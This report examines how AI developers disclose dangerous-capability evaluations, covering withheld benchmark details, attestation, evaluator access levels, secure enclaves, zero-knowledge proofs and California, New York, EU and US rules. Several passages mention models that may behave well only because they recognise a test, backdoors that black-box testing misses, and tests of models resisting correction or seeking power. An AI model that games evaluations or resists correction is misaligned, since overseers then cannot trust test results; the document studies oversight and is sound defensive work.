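Some experts want developers to disclose more about every item when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability (an "inability claim"). The Frontier Model Forum records two reasons. First, if the model can't do the task, an account of its attempts contains little that an attacker could use. Second, the claim supports the case that the model is safe, so outsiders need enough detail to check it. But if a test shows that the model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer may publish little beyond the overall level of risk.

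The first reason applies more to the model's answers than to the questions, which are sensitive whatever the score. The argument also depends on the test result being right. If the model failed only because of weak elicitation, the published material may be more useful to an attacker than the developer thinks. But publishing it gives outsiders a chance to find the mistake, as they did with Meta's hacking tests.

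If developers withhold details mainly after bad results, readers can infer that a report without details is more likely to have had a bad result. Suppose 20 of 100 evaluations have bad results, and developers withhold details after all 20 and, for commercial or other reasons, after 16 of the 80 clean ones. Of the 36 reports without details, 20 (56%) had bad results, compared with 20% of all reports. If developers withheld details equally often after bad and clean results, readers could infer nothing about the result from missing details.

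This inference does little harm when the developer publishes the level of risk anyway, since readers already know the result was bad. It matters more when a developer announces a clean result but stops giving details it used to give, because readers then have good reason to trust the announcement less.

An omission can also reveal hazardous information. The Forum lets developers leave out the specific field of biology after some results. Suppose a company names the field in four reports and writes only "biology" in the fifth. An attacker can guess that the fifth test found something and may be able to work out the field from the earlier reports.

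Developers can prevent this by treating the most hazardous items the same way whatever the result, but they then lose the extra openness that an inability claim would allow. For other items, a company could decide before testing what it will publish for each possible result. McCaslin and colleagues recommend something similar for risk ratings. In their sample text, a company tells the British and American government institutes in advance which results would raise its rating. The institutes could also hold a disclosure plan and later confirm that the company had followed it.

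### Sorting one private benchmark

Suppose a company has a private benchmark of 80 questions about why laboratory work with viruses goes wrong. The company's model scores 55%, and twelve virologists average 40%. The table sorts details of the benchmark into the Forum's tiers, and uses STREAM for details the Forum does not mention.

| Item | What everyone can read | What the company holds back |
|---|---|---|
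| Topic | Fixing failed laboratory work with viruses | How the questions relate to an attack (trusted networks) |
| Question count | 80 | Nothing |
| Redacted example | One question of average difficulty, with the virus and the key steps blacked out | The complete question (private) |
| Grading | Two microbiologists wrote the answer key; an AI grader agreed with human graders on 90% of a sample | The answer key (private) |
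| Human baseline | Twelve virologists averaged 40% in eight hours, with internet access | The virologists' names |
| Elicitation effort | 200 hours of work, five attempts per question, web search | The prompts (trusted networks); any way around the safeguards (private until fixed) |
| Full questions | Nothing | All 80 questions (private) |

Six of the seven items are at least partly public, so a reader can assess much of the evaluation. With 80 questions and a score of 55%, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points. The model's 15-point lead is therefore probably real, although having only twelve virologists adds some uncertainty. A reader could also object that five attempts per question were too few, or that the virologists should have had more time.

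But the reader can't tell whether the questions are good. They might be trivial or repetitive, or the answer key might contain errors. The company also chose the one example it published.

### Letting a third party vouch for a withheld item

Attestation, the independent vouching that STREAM allows, can help fill this gap. The outside body would examine the questions, answer key and prompts. McCaslin and colleagues expect companies to need attestation for elicitation, because sometimes only sensitive details can show how thorough the work was. Companies can also leave out their methods for getting past safeguards if they share them with at least one outside body. For any other item, a company can use an attestation if it reasonably believes publication would not be in the public interest.

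The value of an attestation depends on its content, which STREAM largely leaves open. The statement "The company shared its questions with us" shows only that someone received the questions. For the invented benchmark, a better statement would be that two outside virologists read all 80 questions, judged 65 of them relevant to the threat model and found three errors in the answer key. They might add that a week of further elicitation raised the model's score by only four points. Readers would still have to trust these virologists, but a second reviewer with the same access could check each claim.

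Attestation also helps readers judge why a company withheld details of a test. A company with a sound test and a real concern about hazard loses little by showing its questions to a government institute, but one with a weak test has a reason to avoid this. If attestation became common, readers could be more suspicious of a company that withheld an item and had nobody vouch for it.

### How Meta divides public and private tests

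Meta used a similar division in its May 2026 *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, which covers a fairly small programming model (CWM) that anyone can download. Meta sorted its biology and chemistry tests into public tests, private tests of skills with both helpful and harmful uses, and private tests of high-risk work.

Meta kept the high-risk questions private but explained how it had built them. For one test, Meta and outside experts chose 15 low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones. The experts wrote 60 laboratory protocols for these organisms, and the protocols became the basis for 400 multiple-choice questions. CWM scored 43.6% (± 4.7 points), and three other open models scored between 46.0% and 51.0%.

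Meta did not name the organisms or print a sample question. It also gave no human score for either of the high-risk tests it developed, although it gave one (31%) for SecureBio's high-risk test on human pathogens. The missing scores are therefore probably not due to hazard, and Meta may not have tried its own questions on human experts. Readers can see that CWM is no better than other open models on these two tests, but not how any of the models compares with a biologist.

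Meta was more open about elicitation, the item that divided the Forum's experts. It tried six prompt settings on some of the biology questions, from no system prompt to an imaginary panel of three world-renowned experts, and it printed every prompt. CWM scored between 20.2% and 24.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test and tended to do best with a short prompt or none. These prompts would help an attacker very little, and they let readers see how hard Meta had tried to draw out the model's capabilities.

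This is some evidence for publishing ordinary prompting methods. It is weaker evidence about powerful elicitation, because Meta did not try retraining CWM to remove its safeguards. Meta also claimed only that CWM added no danger beyond that of existing open models, and evaluators can disclose more about a claim like this than about a finding of danger.

Meta left out its results on whether its model CWM resisted correction or sought power because it thought the research was too immature to interpret, not because the details were hazardous. It had found nothing concerning, so an omitted result is not necessarily a bad one.

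### The bird-flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Sharing information only within a trusted network requires an organisation to run it. Two papers on H5N1 bird flu showed how difficult this can be. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered the virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread among people. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

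US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent panel, whether the journals should publish them. The board could advise but had no legal authority over publication, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

In December 2011, all 23 members of the board recommended redaction, according to *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012). The journals would publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments, and researchers with a need to know would get those details privately. The journals agreed, but *Science* wanted the US government to provide a "written, transparent plan" for giving the details to every responsible scientist who asked for them as part of their work.

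The board met again at the end of March 2012 and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority said the revised papers did not seem to give anyone a near-term way to cause harm. One of the researchers had clarified that the altered virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air. The majority also thought knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and withholding them could damage international cooperation on flu. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data could be misused immediately, while the benefits for surveillance were unlikely to come soon.

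Another, practical reason was that nobody had set up the trusted network. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) records that the board asked in March about a secure way to share the details and learned that officials had not yet found one. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that redaction could not be made to work because there was no good international mechanism and "no agency was willing to take it on". American and Dutch restrictions on exporting sensitive information were another obstacle, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*.

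It is hard to know how much each reason mattered. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reported that Kawaoka credited a better understanding of the public-health benefits. The majority called for a sharing mechanism but did not list its absence among the reasons to publish. Its absence still changed the choice, because redaction would do much more harm than it had seemed to in December if the flu laboratories that needed the details could not get them. A member could then reasonably have changed sides while remaining just as worried about misuse.

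AI developers have an easier task in one respect, because they can show their questions to a few institutes and evaluators they already work with, whereas the flu details had to reach laboratories and health officials in many countries. But this small network would do little to help a university researcher who wants to design better tests.

### Who decides, who is trusted and what is ever released

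Under the Forum's scheme, each developer sorts its own evaluations. The developer knows the material best, but it can benefit from hiding a poor test and may lack the classified intelligence needed to judge who could misuse a detail. Members of the NSABB split two to one over Fouchier's flu paper even though they had security clearances and had heard a classified briefing. The board later wrote that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

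An outside board can have problems too. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the flu research and also received the board's advice. It denied an accusation that it had biased the second review (CIDRAP, *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*).

The Frontier Model Forum lists the kinds of people who might belong to a trusted network, but it sets no admission criteria and offers no appeal to those left out. Other AI developers are on the list, while an academic critic would have to qualify as a trusted member of the research community, and the companies would presumably decide who qualifies. In the flu case, *Science* had asked for a broader rule that would give access to all responsible scientists who needed the details for their work. Governments can also use secrecy and export laws to overrule a company's choice. The Dutch government used export controls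 to temporarily stop Fouchier from submitting his revised paper, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*.

The Forum describes when information can be released later for only one kind of item. A developer may share a specific weakness in a model more widely after fixing it or after a set period, such as 12 months. The Forum makes no similar provision for threat models, prompts or retired questions. It plans to review its guidelines regularly, but it does not ask companies to review what they have already withheld or to keep a public list of it. Outsiders therefore have no reliable way to know whether anything has moved to a more open tier.

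In its November 2012 draft, the NSABB suggested that scientists might delay releasing a flu finding until vaccines or other countermeasures were widely available. An AI company could similarly record a condition for releasing each withheld item, such as retiring the benchmark or fixing the safeguard. Someone would have to check the item again when the condition was met, because advances in technology can also make old information more dangerous.

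The flu papers moved to a more open tier within four months. The researchers wanted to publish them, two journals were waiting, and 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries had called for full publication after a World Health Organization meeting. When an AI company withholds part of an evaluation, there may be nobody outside the company who knows enough about it to ask for its release.

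## Controlled access for outside evaluators

An outside evaluator who has seen a company's withheld material can ask for its release and check whether the company's conclusions hold. Structured access allows this without giving the evaluator a copy of the model. Toby Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance, set out the idea in 2022. The developer keeps control of the model and lets people use it through an interface that limits what they can do. Customers already use most commercial models this way, but an evaluator needs fewer restrictions and more information than a customer gets.

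### Model access, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator's access by what they can do with the model, what the company discloses about it, and how much time they have.

With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access also shows some of the numbers behind an answer, such as the probability of each possible next token, and lets the evaluator retrain the model on new data. With white-box access, the evaluator can inspect and change all the model's internal activity. Even then, the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) can stay on the developer's servers.

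A company can give outside evaluators information about its training data, the settings and tools of the released product, its own test results, and its safeguards. For test results, it can give a bare assurance, describe its methods, or hand over full reports and transcripts. OpenAI once gave METR a bare assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own.

Charnock and colleagues combine these options into three levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

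| Level | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, including versions without safeguards; basic facts about training data and internal tests; details of the safeguards; at least 20 working days | That the model can do the dangerous things the evaluator got it to do | Whether better elicitation would reveal more |
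| AL2 | Token probabilities, control of sampling, and retraining; a detailed account of the company's test methods | How likely a given answer is; what the model can do after retraining | Whether the company's reported results are right; behaviour that only the model's internals would reveal |
| AL3 | White-box access; full internal reports and transcripts; a breakdown of the training data; more than 20 working days | Whether the company's results match its records; some abilities that ordinary prompting misses | How well the newest methods work on closed models |

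At AL1, it is much easier to show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, because a model's failure to show a dangerous capability may only reflect weak elicitation. Black-box methods are also unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input.

Token probabilities help evaluators estimate how rare an answer is. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.9999^1000), but if a million users each ask once, about 100 of them will get it. At AL2, the evaluator can calculate the answer's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, without waiting for it to appear, but only if they have thought to look for that answer.

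Deeper access is riskier for the developer. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, an evaluator could misuse a version without safeguards, and an evaluator who works with several companies could carry secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with measures that other industries use, such as accounts that expire, logs of what each person opened, and on-site reading rooms. They also think leading developers could feasibly provide AL2, and several had already offered parts of it. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator seemed to have tested a closed model with full white-box access.

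### From a week of testing to embedded evaluators

Companies have often given evaluators less time than even AL1's 20 working days, a figure taken from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, and the UK's AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues. In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but has little time to build a new test or repeat one that went wrong.

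Sonnet 4.5 showed low rates of deception, but Apollo was concerned that the model might have behaved well because it recognised the tests. To investigate this, an evaluator would want more time and access to the model's internal activity and the company's own transcripts. Access to token probabilities can partly make up for a short deadline, because the evaluator can repeat each test fewer times. Extensive documentation doesn't make up for a short deadline, because the evaluator has no time to read it.

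By September 2026, Apollo Research was arguing that even a long test of the finished model comes too late. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) points out that the hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before release, and the danger then depends partly on how the company monitors the model and how staff respond to warnings. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself. The argument still exposes a gap in the three access levels, which cover earlier versions of the model and rules for employees but define time as a period of testing before release.

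Companies have begun to offer evaluators continuing access, as Anthropic has done with METR. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but wrote that the terms did not meet chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI said it was meeting its commitments under a separate agreement, the White House Accord.

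### When both sides have secrets

Structured access protects the developer's secrets, but evaluators have secrets too, above all their private test questions.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes two privacy problems. One occurs when the evaluator needs information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and the other when the owner needs information that the evaluator wants to keep private. The paper calls it a mutual privacy problem when both occur.

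The owner needs assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and handling secrets safely. Watching what the evaluator does is the easiest way to get this, but it also reveals the evaluator's questions, which the owner doesn't need to know.

Evaluators usually test a closed model through the developer's interface, so the developer could record every prompt. Some developers promise certain customers that they will keep no data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator can verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set away from the company.

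A developer that knows the test can also prepare for it. Volkswagen programmed some of its cars to detect an official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and to pollute less during the test. An AI developer would not need to program its model to detect a test, because the developer usually knows when an evaluator is testing the model, and it controls the model throughout.

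But keeping an evaluator's methods secret from the developer can make a test worse. After an early audit by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators could get much of this benefit from better access and information, even if they sometimes have to rediscover what the developer already knows. This argument is less convincing when evaluators have only a week to run their tests.

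### How a secure enclave works

One solution is a neutral intermediary who sees both sides' secrets, if the two can find one they trust. A secure enclave, which is a protected part of a computer, does a similar job. It encrypts everything in its memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to sign statements about the software it is running.

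Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and an evaluator can use one:

1. One side rents a machine with an enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
2. The enclave produces a signed hash of all its software. Each side checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of the software it expects.
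3. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it. The evaluator uploads the questions and the scoring code.
4. Each side reviews the other's code, with the secret parts blacked out. A program confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. When both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the agreed results to one or both of them.

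If all this works, each side knows that the approved software ran on a genuine chip and that the other side saw none of its secrets. Each side still has to trust that the chip maker and the cloud company are not colluding against it. It also has to trust the chip's lowest layers of software, which the manufacturer keeps secret, and hope that the other layers have no security flaws.

Encrypting the memory adds a computing overhead of less than 5%, according to a figure Trask and colleagues take from NVIDIA, which makes the chips. They found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacles. The method is easier to use for a fixed list of questions than for an agent that needs the internet, because the enclave has to block unapproved outgoing messages.

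### The Gemini pilot

In 2024 Anthropic and the UK's AISI tested an enclave using only public material: GPT-2, an old model, and five rows of a biology dataset. The first test in which both sides had real secrets to protect was in 2026, on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two trials. In the first, AVERI, a nonprofit research institute, used unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. In the second, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts.

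In Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote that Google could not see the evaluators' prompts. The technical report by Trask and colleagues adds important qualifications. Google could not easily run Gemini on open-source components alone, so AVERI had to accept some code that it could neither inspect nor check against the approved list. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system exactly to confirm what was in it, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on the enclave's software.

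Google owned the model, supplied the cloud computers and vouched for the software, so AVERI still had to place some trust in the company it was hiding its questions from. The guarantee is therefore weakest against the model's owner, where an evaluator most needs it. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the questions. A more convincing trial would run on another company's cloud and have the software checked independently.

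The pilot was also small. Gemini Flash Lite fitted on a machine with a single 80-gigabyte graphics chip. The largest models need many connected machines, and Trask and colleagues describe that setup as the next step. The MLCommons prompts mainly tested whether the model would give harmful answers, on subjects from weapons to hate speech, so the pilot gives little evidence on whether the method suits a difficult test of biological or hacking skill.

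### How a zero-knowledge proof works

An enclave can't show that the model a company uploaded is the one its customers later use. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a company could submit one version for evaluation and use another in its product. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, can help with this.

Suppose Ben is colour-blind, and Ana tells him that his two balls are different colours. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. If she is right all 20 times, Ben is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know what either colour is.

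A developer can use the same principle to prove which model gave an answer:

1. It publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which fixes them without revealing them, much like the hashes in Anthropic's ledger of software flaws.
2. The evaluator sends a question, and the model answers.
3. The developer calculates a proof that the committed weights produce this answer to this question.
4. The evaluator checks the proof without seeing the weights.

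In November 2026, Anthropic and its academic partners published a prototype called FlashProve. It uses a type of proof called a zkSNARK, which is short and, unlike Ben's game, needs no back-and-forth. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests using such proofs in consumer products and internal security, and to help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. If customers' answers came with proofs tied to the same commitment as the evaluator's, customers would know they were using the model the evaluator tested.

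The main obstacle is computing overhead. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts it at 70 to 95 times. At that rate, an hour of ordinary computing would take three to four days on the same machines.

A developer may not need to prove every answer. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes checking random samples of records that a developer has committed to in advance. If a developer secretly used another model for 1% of 100,000 answers, and an evaluator demanded proofs for 300 chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one substitution would be 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Proving 300 answers at FlashProve's rate would add 21% to 29% to the cost of the whole run. This works only if the developer commits to all the answers before learning which ones the evaluator will check. The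 proposal's preferred method for now is to examine the records on isolated computers, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback once they mature.

This kind of proof doesn't hide the evaluator's questions, because the developer has to run the model on them. Bucknall and colleagues found the same limitation in earlier proposals to audit models with zero-knowledge proofs.

| | Developer's usual interface | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
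|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the model from the evaluator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hides the questions from the developer | No | Yes | No |
| Can show that customers get the tested model | No | No | Yes, if their answers also come with proofs |
| What the evaluator must trust | The developer | The chip maker, the cloud company and the software | The cryptography and the proof software |
| Extra computing | None | Under 5% | 70 to 95 times for each answer proved |

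Neither an enclave nor a proof shows that a test was good. An enclave runs badly written questions just as it runs good ones, and a proof can confirm that an answer came from the right model even if the evaluator's elicitation was poor.

### Access without public evidence

After leading companies had promised to give outside evaluators access, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (September 2026) addressed how to make the results useful. The Gemini pilot illustrates the problem, since neither Google DeepMind's announcement nor the technical report gives the model's scores. The pilot showed that two organisations could test a model while keeping their secrets from each other, but readers of those documents learned nothing about how safe Gemini was.

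Double-blind testing can make a result harder to check. Neither the developer nor the public can see the questions, so neither can point out a mistake in the answer key. Bucknall and colleagues find the argument for public scrutiny of evaluators compelling. They suggest that an accreditation body could check evaluators' quality, or that evaluators could keep tests private only where the subject is sensitive. Evaluators could also publish redacted sample questions and human scores, as developers are meant to do under the STREAM standard.

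The science is another weak point. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported many questions about the state of the science and the field's independence, even as Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators. Apollo's difficulty with Sonnet 4.5 illustrates the scientific problem. An evaluator with excellent access can still reach the wrong conclusion if a model behaves well only because it recognises a test.

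Confidentiality agreements can keep outside evaluators from telling the public what they learned. An expert who could criticise a company freely using public information may, after signing, have to clear each statement with the company or avoid the subject altogether for fear of revealing a secret. Giving access to a company's most capable critics could therefore reduce the number of people who are free to criticise it.

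In September, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published an open letter about such terms, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories want companies to limit the scope of confidentiality agreements and let evaluators publish their findings and evidence. They also want evaluators to be able to speak to a company's board without going through management, and to say where they disagree with each other or with employees.

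These terms would help, but they leave room for large redactions. Under the letter, a company could remove material to protect critical interests in intellectual property, among other reasons. Anthropic gave a similar reason for cutting most of the best evidence from METR's November assessment. The terms also include a time limit on the redaction process, but don't specify when a company should restore what it removed.

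### Whether access widens the circle

So far, companies have given deep access to a few organisations, some of which work with more than one company. METR works inside Anthropic and has an agreement with OpenAI, and Apollo has tested models from both. Companies have good reasons to choose experienced evaluators, especially when those evaluators will see their most valuable secrets. But experience inside one company makes an evaluator the obvious choice for the next, and newcomers have no way to get that experience.

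Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that this circle is too close to the industry. He examined AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, and found that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his fictional example, an evaluator gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, takes funding from his father's charity, and receives a generous job offer from the company during the evaluation. These loopholes are not evidence that any real evaluator has changed a result because of them.

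His most important objection is that an evaluator may soften a report out of fear that the developer won't invite it back, and no disclosure form would reveal this. The fear is reasonable because, as Bucknall and colleagues note, a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can decline to work with it.

Rotation would reduce this pressure if evaluators served fixed terms and someone other than the company chose their successors. An evaluator that has to leave after two years, whatever it finds, has less reason to please the company. However, each new team would need time to learn how the company works, and more people would know its secrets. Rotation also wouldn't stop an evaluator's staff from hoping for jobs at the company.

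Open applications would do more to bring in new evaluators. A company could publish its criteria, accept proposals from anyone and explain its refusals. It would still have to vet people carefully before giving them a model without safeguards. Enclaves could lower the barrier for benchmarks, because a university group could submit its questions and receive only the overall scores, without handling the model or any dangerous answers. But the group couldn't read the answers to find out whether the model had refused or failed. Small groups may also lack the lawyers and engineers needed to set up a test, so standard contracts and ready-made software would help them more than faster chips.

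Outside evaluators also need funding, since only people with another source of income can work unpaid. The Forum's letter calls for funding that continues even when an evaluator reaches unflattering conclusions. A shared fund could provide this if AI companies paid into it without choosing who received the money. Charitable funding can also be independent, but donors would have to disclose any stakes in AI companies to answer Bak-Coleman's objection.

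Researchers without special access would benefit from a legal safe harbour, in which a developer promises not to punish people who break its usual terms of use while testing a model within agreed limits. A student could then probe a public model's safeguards without risking a lawsuit or a closed account. These researchers can test only the released version, with its safeguards and usage limits in place, so they can't warn anyone before the release. But they don't have to let the developer redact their findings.

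## What governments require to be disclosed and what they keep secret

Unlike the terms of an outside evaluation, a disclosure law does not need the developer's agreement. California, New York and the European Union have written rules for developers of the most advanced models, and all three sets of rules allow some secrecy. Governments also test models themselves, and the US government has refused to publish even the rules of its testing programme.

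### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It was the first American state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

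Such a developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk and what it does about the results. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, which it can include in its model report.

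AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, which lets developers redact information to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer that does so must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted text for five years.

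Neither embarrassment nor the risk of contamination is a permitted ground for redaction, although a company could try to call its private test questions a trade secret. The duty to justify a redaction should also discourage notes like the one in Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, which gave two reasons for the cuts without identifying which applied to each.

A bigger weakness is that SB 53 requires only summaries. A developer must justify its redactions, but it can leave the human baseline or the elicitation effort out of a summary without redacting anything. Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini, which gave scores but no human baselines, might well have satisfied the law.

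No authority automatically receives the unredacted text. California's Attorney General can sue over a document that breaks the law, and could presumably demand the full version during the lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect a violation. An employee could provide one, because SB 53 protects safety staff who report violations or serious dangers to the Attorney General. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company with these duties.

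Developers give some information only to the state of California. Every three months, large developers normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public can't obtain these documents under the state's public-records law. From 2027, the office will give the legislature and the governor an annual report that combines information about incidents without naming companies.

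### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed a stricter law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Developers would have had to make unredacted safety protocols available to the state's homeland security division and attorney general, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. They would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted audit report.

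New York never put that version into practice. The governor had signed it on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. As Cooley explains, the amendments removed the audit and a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has almost the same redaction clause as SB 53. Companies must keep the unredacted documents for five years, but the clause no longer requires them to show the documents to anyone.

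New York is still stricter than California in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and repeat violations can cost $3 million each. A new office in the state's financial regulator will also be able to consider further reporting or publication requirements. It could perhaps use this power to ask for fuller versions of redacted documents. SB 53 gives California's authorities no similar power. But the amendments to New York's law removed the original protection for employees who report safety concerns.

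New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. In March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, which could affect both the RAISE Act and California's law.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for developers, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice offers them a voluntary way to show they comply. The European Commission says the Code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

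Under a chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), companies tell the regulator far more than the public. By the time a company puts a model on the market, it normally gives the EU's AI Office a full model report, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The company publishes only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks. It can remove material from the summary to keep its safeguards effective or to protect sensitive commercial information, and it doesn't have to tell readers what it removed or why.

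The Code's separate transparency chapter covers basic technical documentation. Companies give this documentation to the AI Office on request. The chapter only recommends publishing it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | A framework; summaries of risk assessments and their results | The same | Summaries of the framework and model report, where necessary |
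| What authorities get | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | The same, plus a statement of who owns the company | The full framework and model report; incident reports |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | In public: effective safeguards, sensitive commercial information. To the AI Office: national security law |
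| Must the company explain redactions to the public? | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | Yes, on the same terms | No |
| Who sees the full version | No authority automatically | No authority automatically | The AI Office |
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Voluntary; published in July 2025 |

In California, the public can learn why a company removed a passage, but no official routinely checks whether the reason is true. EU officials can check the full report, though the public may not know that anything is missing. A law could require both public explanations and full access for regulators without revealing more hazardous detail to the public.

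### The unpublished US testing framework

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs federal agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also gave the agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. Under this framework, a developer can give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

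Ten days later, the Commerce Department showed that it could restrict models by other means. It gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with an export-control directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A limited group of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 first, and the department lifted all controls on June 30. The government did not say who the partners were or how it had chosen them.

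On August 3, the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework but would not reveal its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The executive order classifies the hacking tests and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that leaving things unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

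On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework from four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act and asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was using. It made the same requests about GOLD EAGLE, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws. The group sued on September 1. By then, none of the four had produced a record.

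According to press reports summarised in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), the framework covers only closed models and restricts even the company's own employees from using a model during the government's review. The model reportedly stays in a high-security environment that logs access, and officials from several parts of the administration review it.

Protect Democracy wants the government to test models rigorously but objects to secret rules. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that companies the government excluded can't find out why. The public also can't tell whether officials are choosing trusted partners for good reasons or as a favour.

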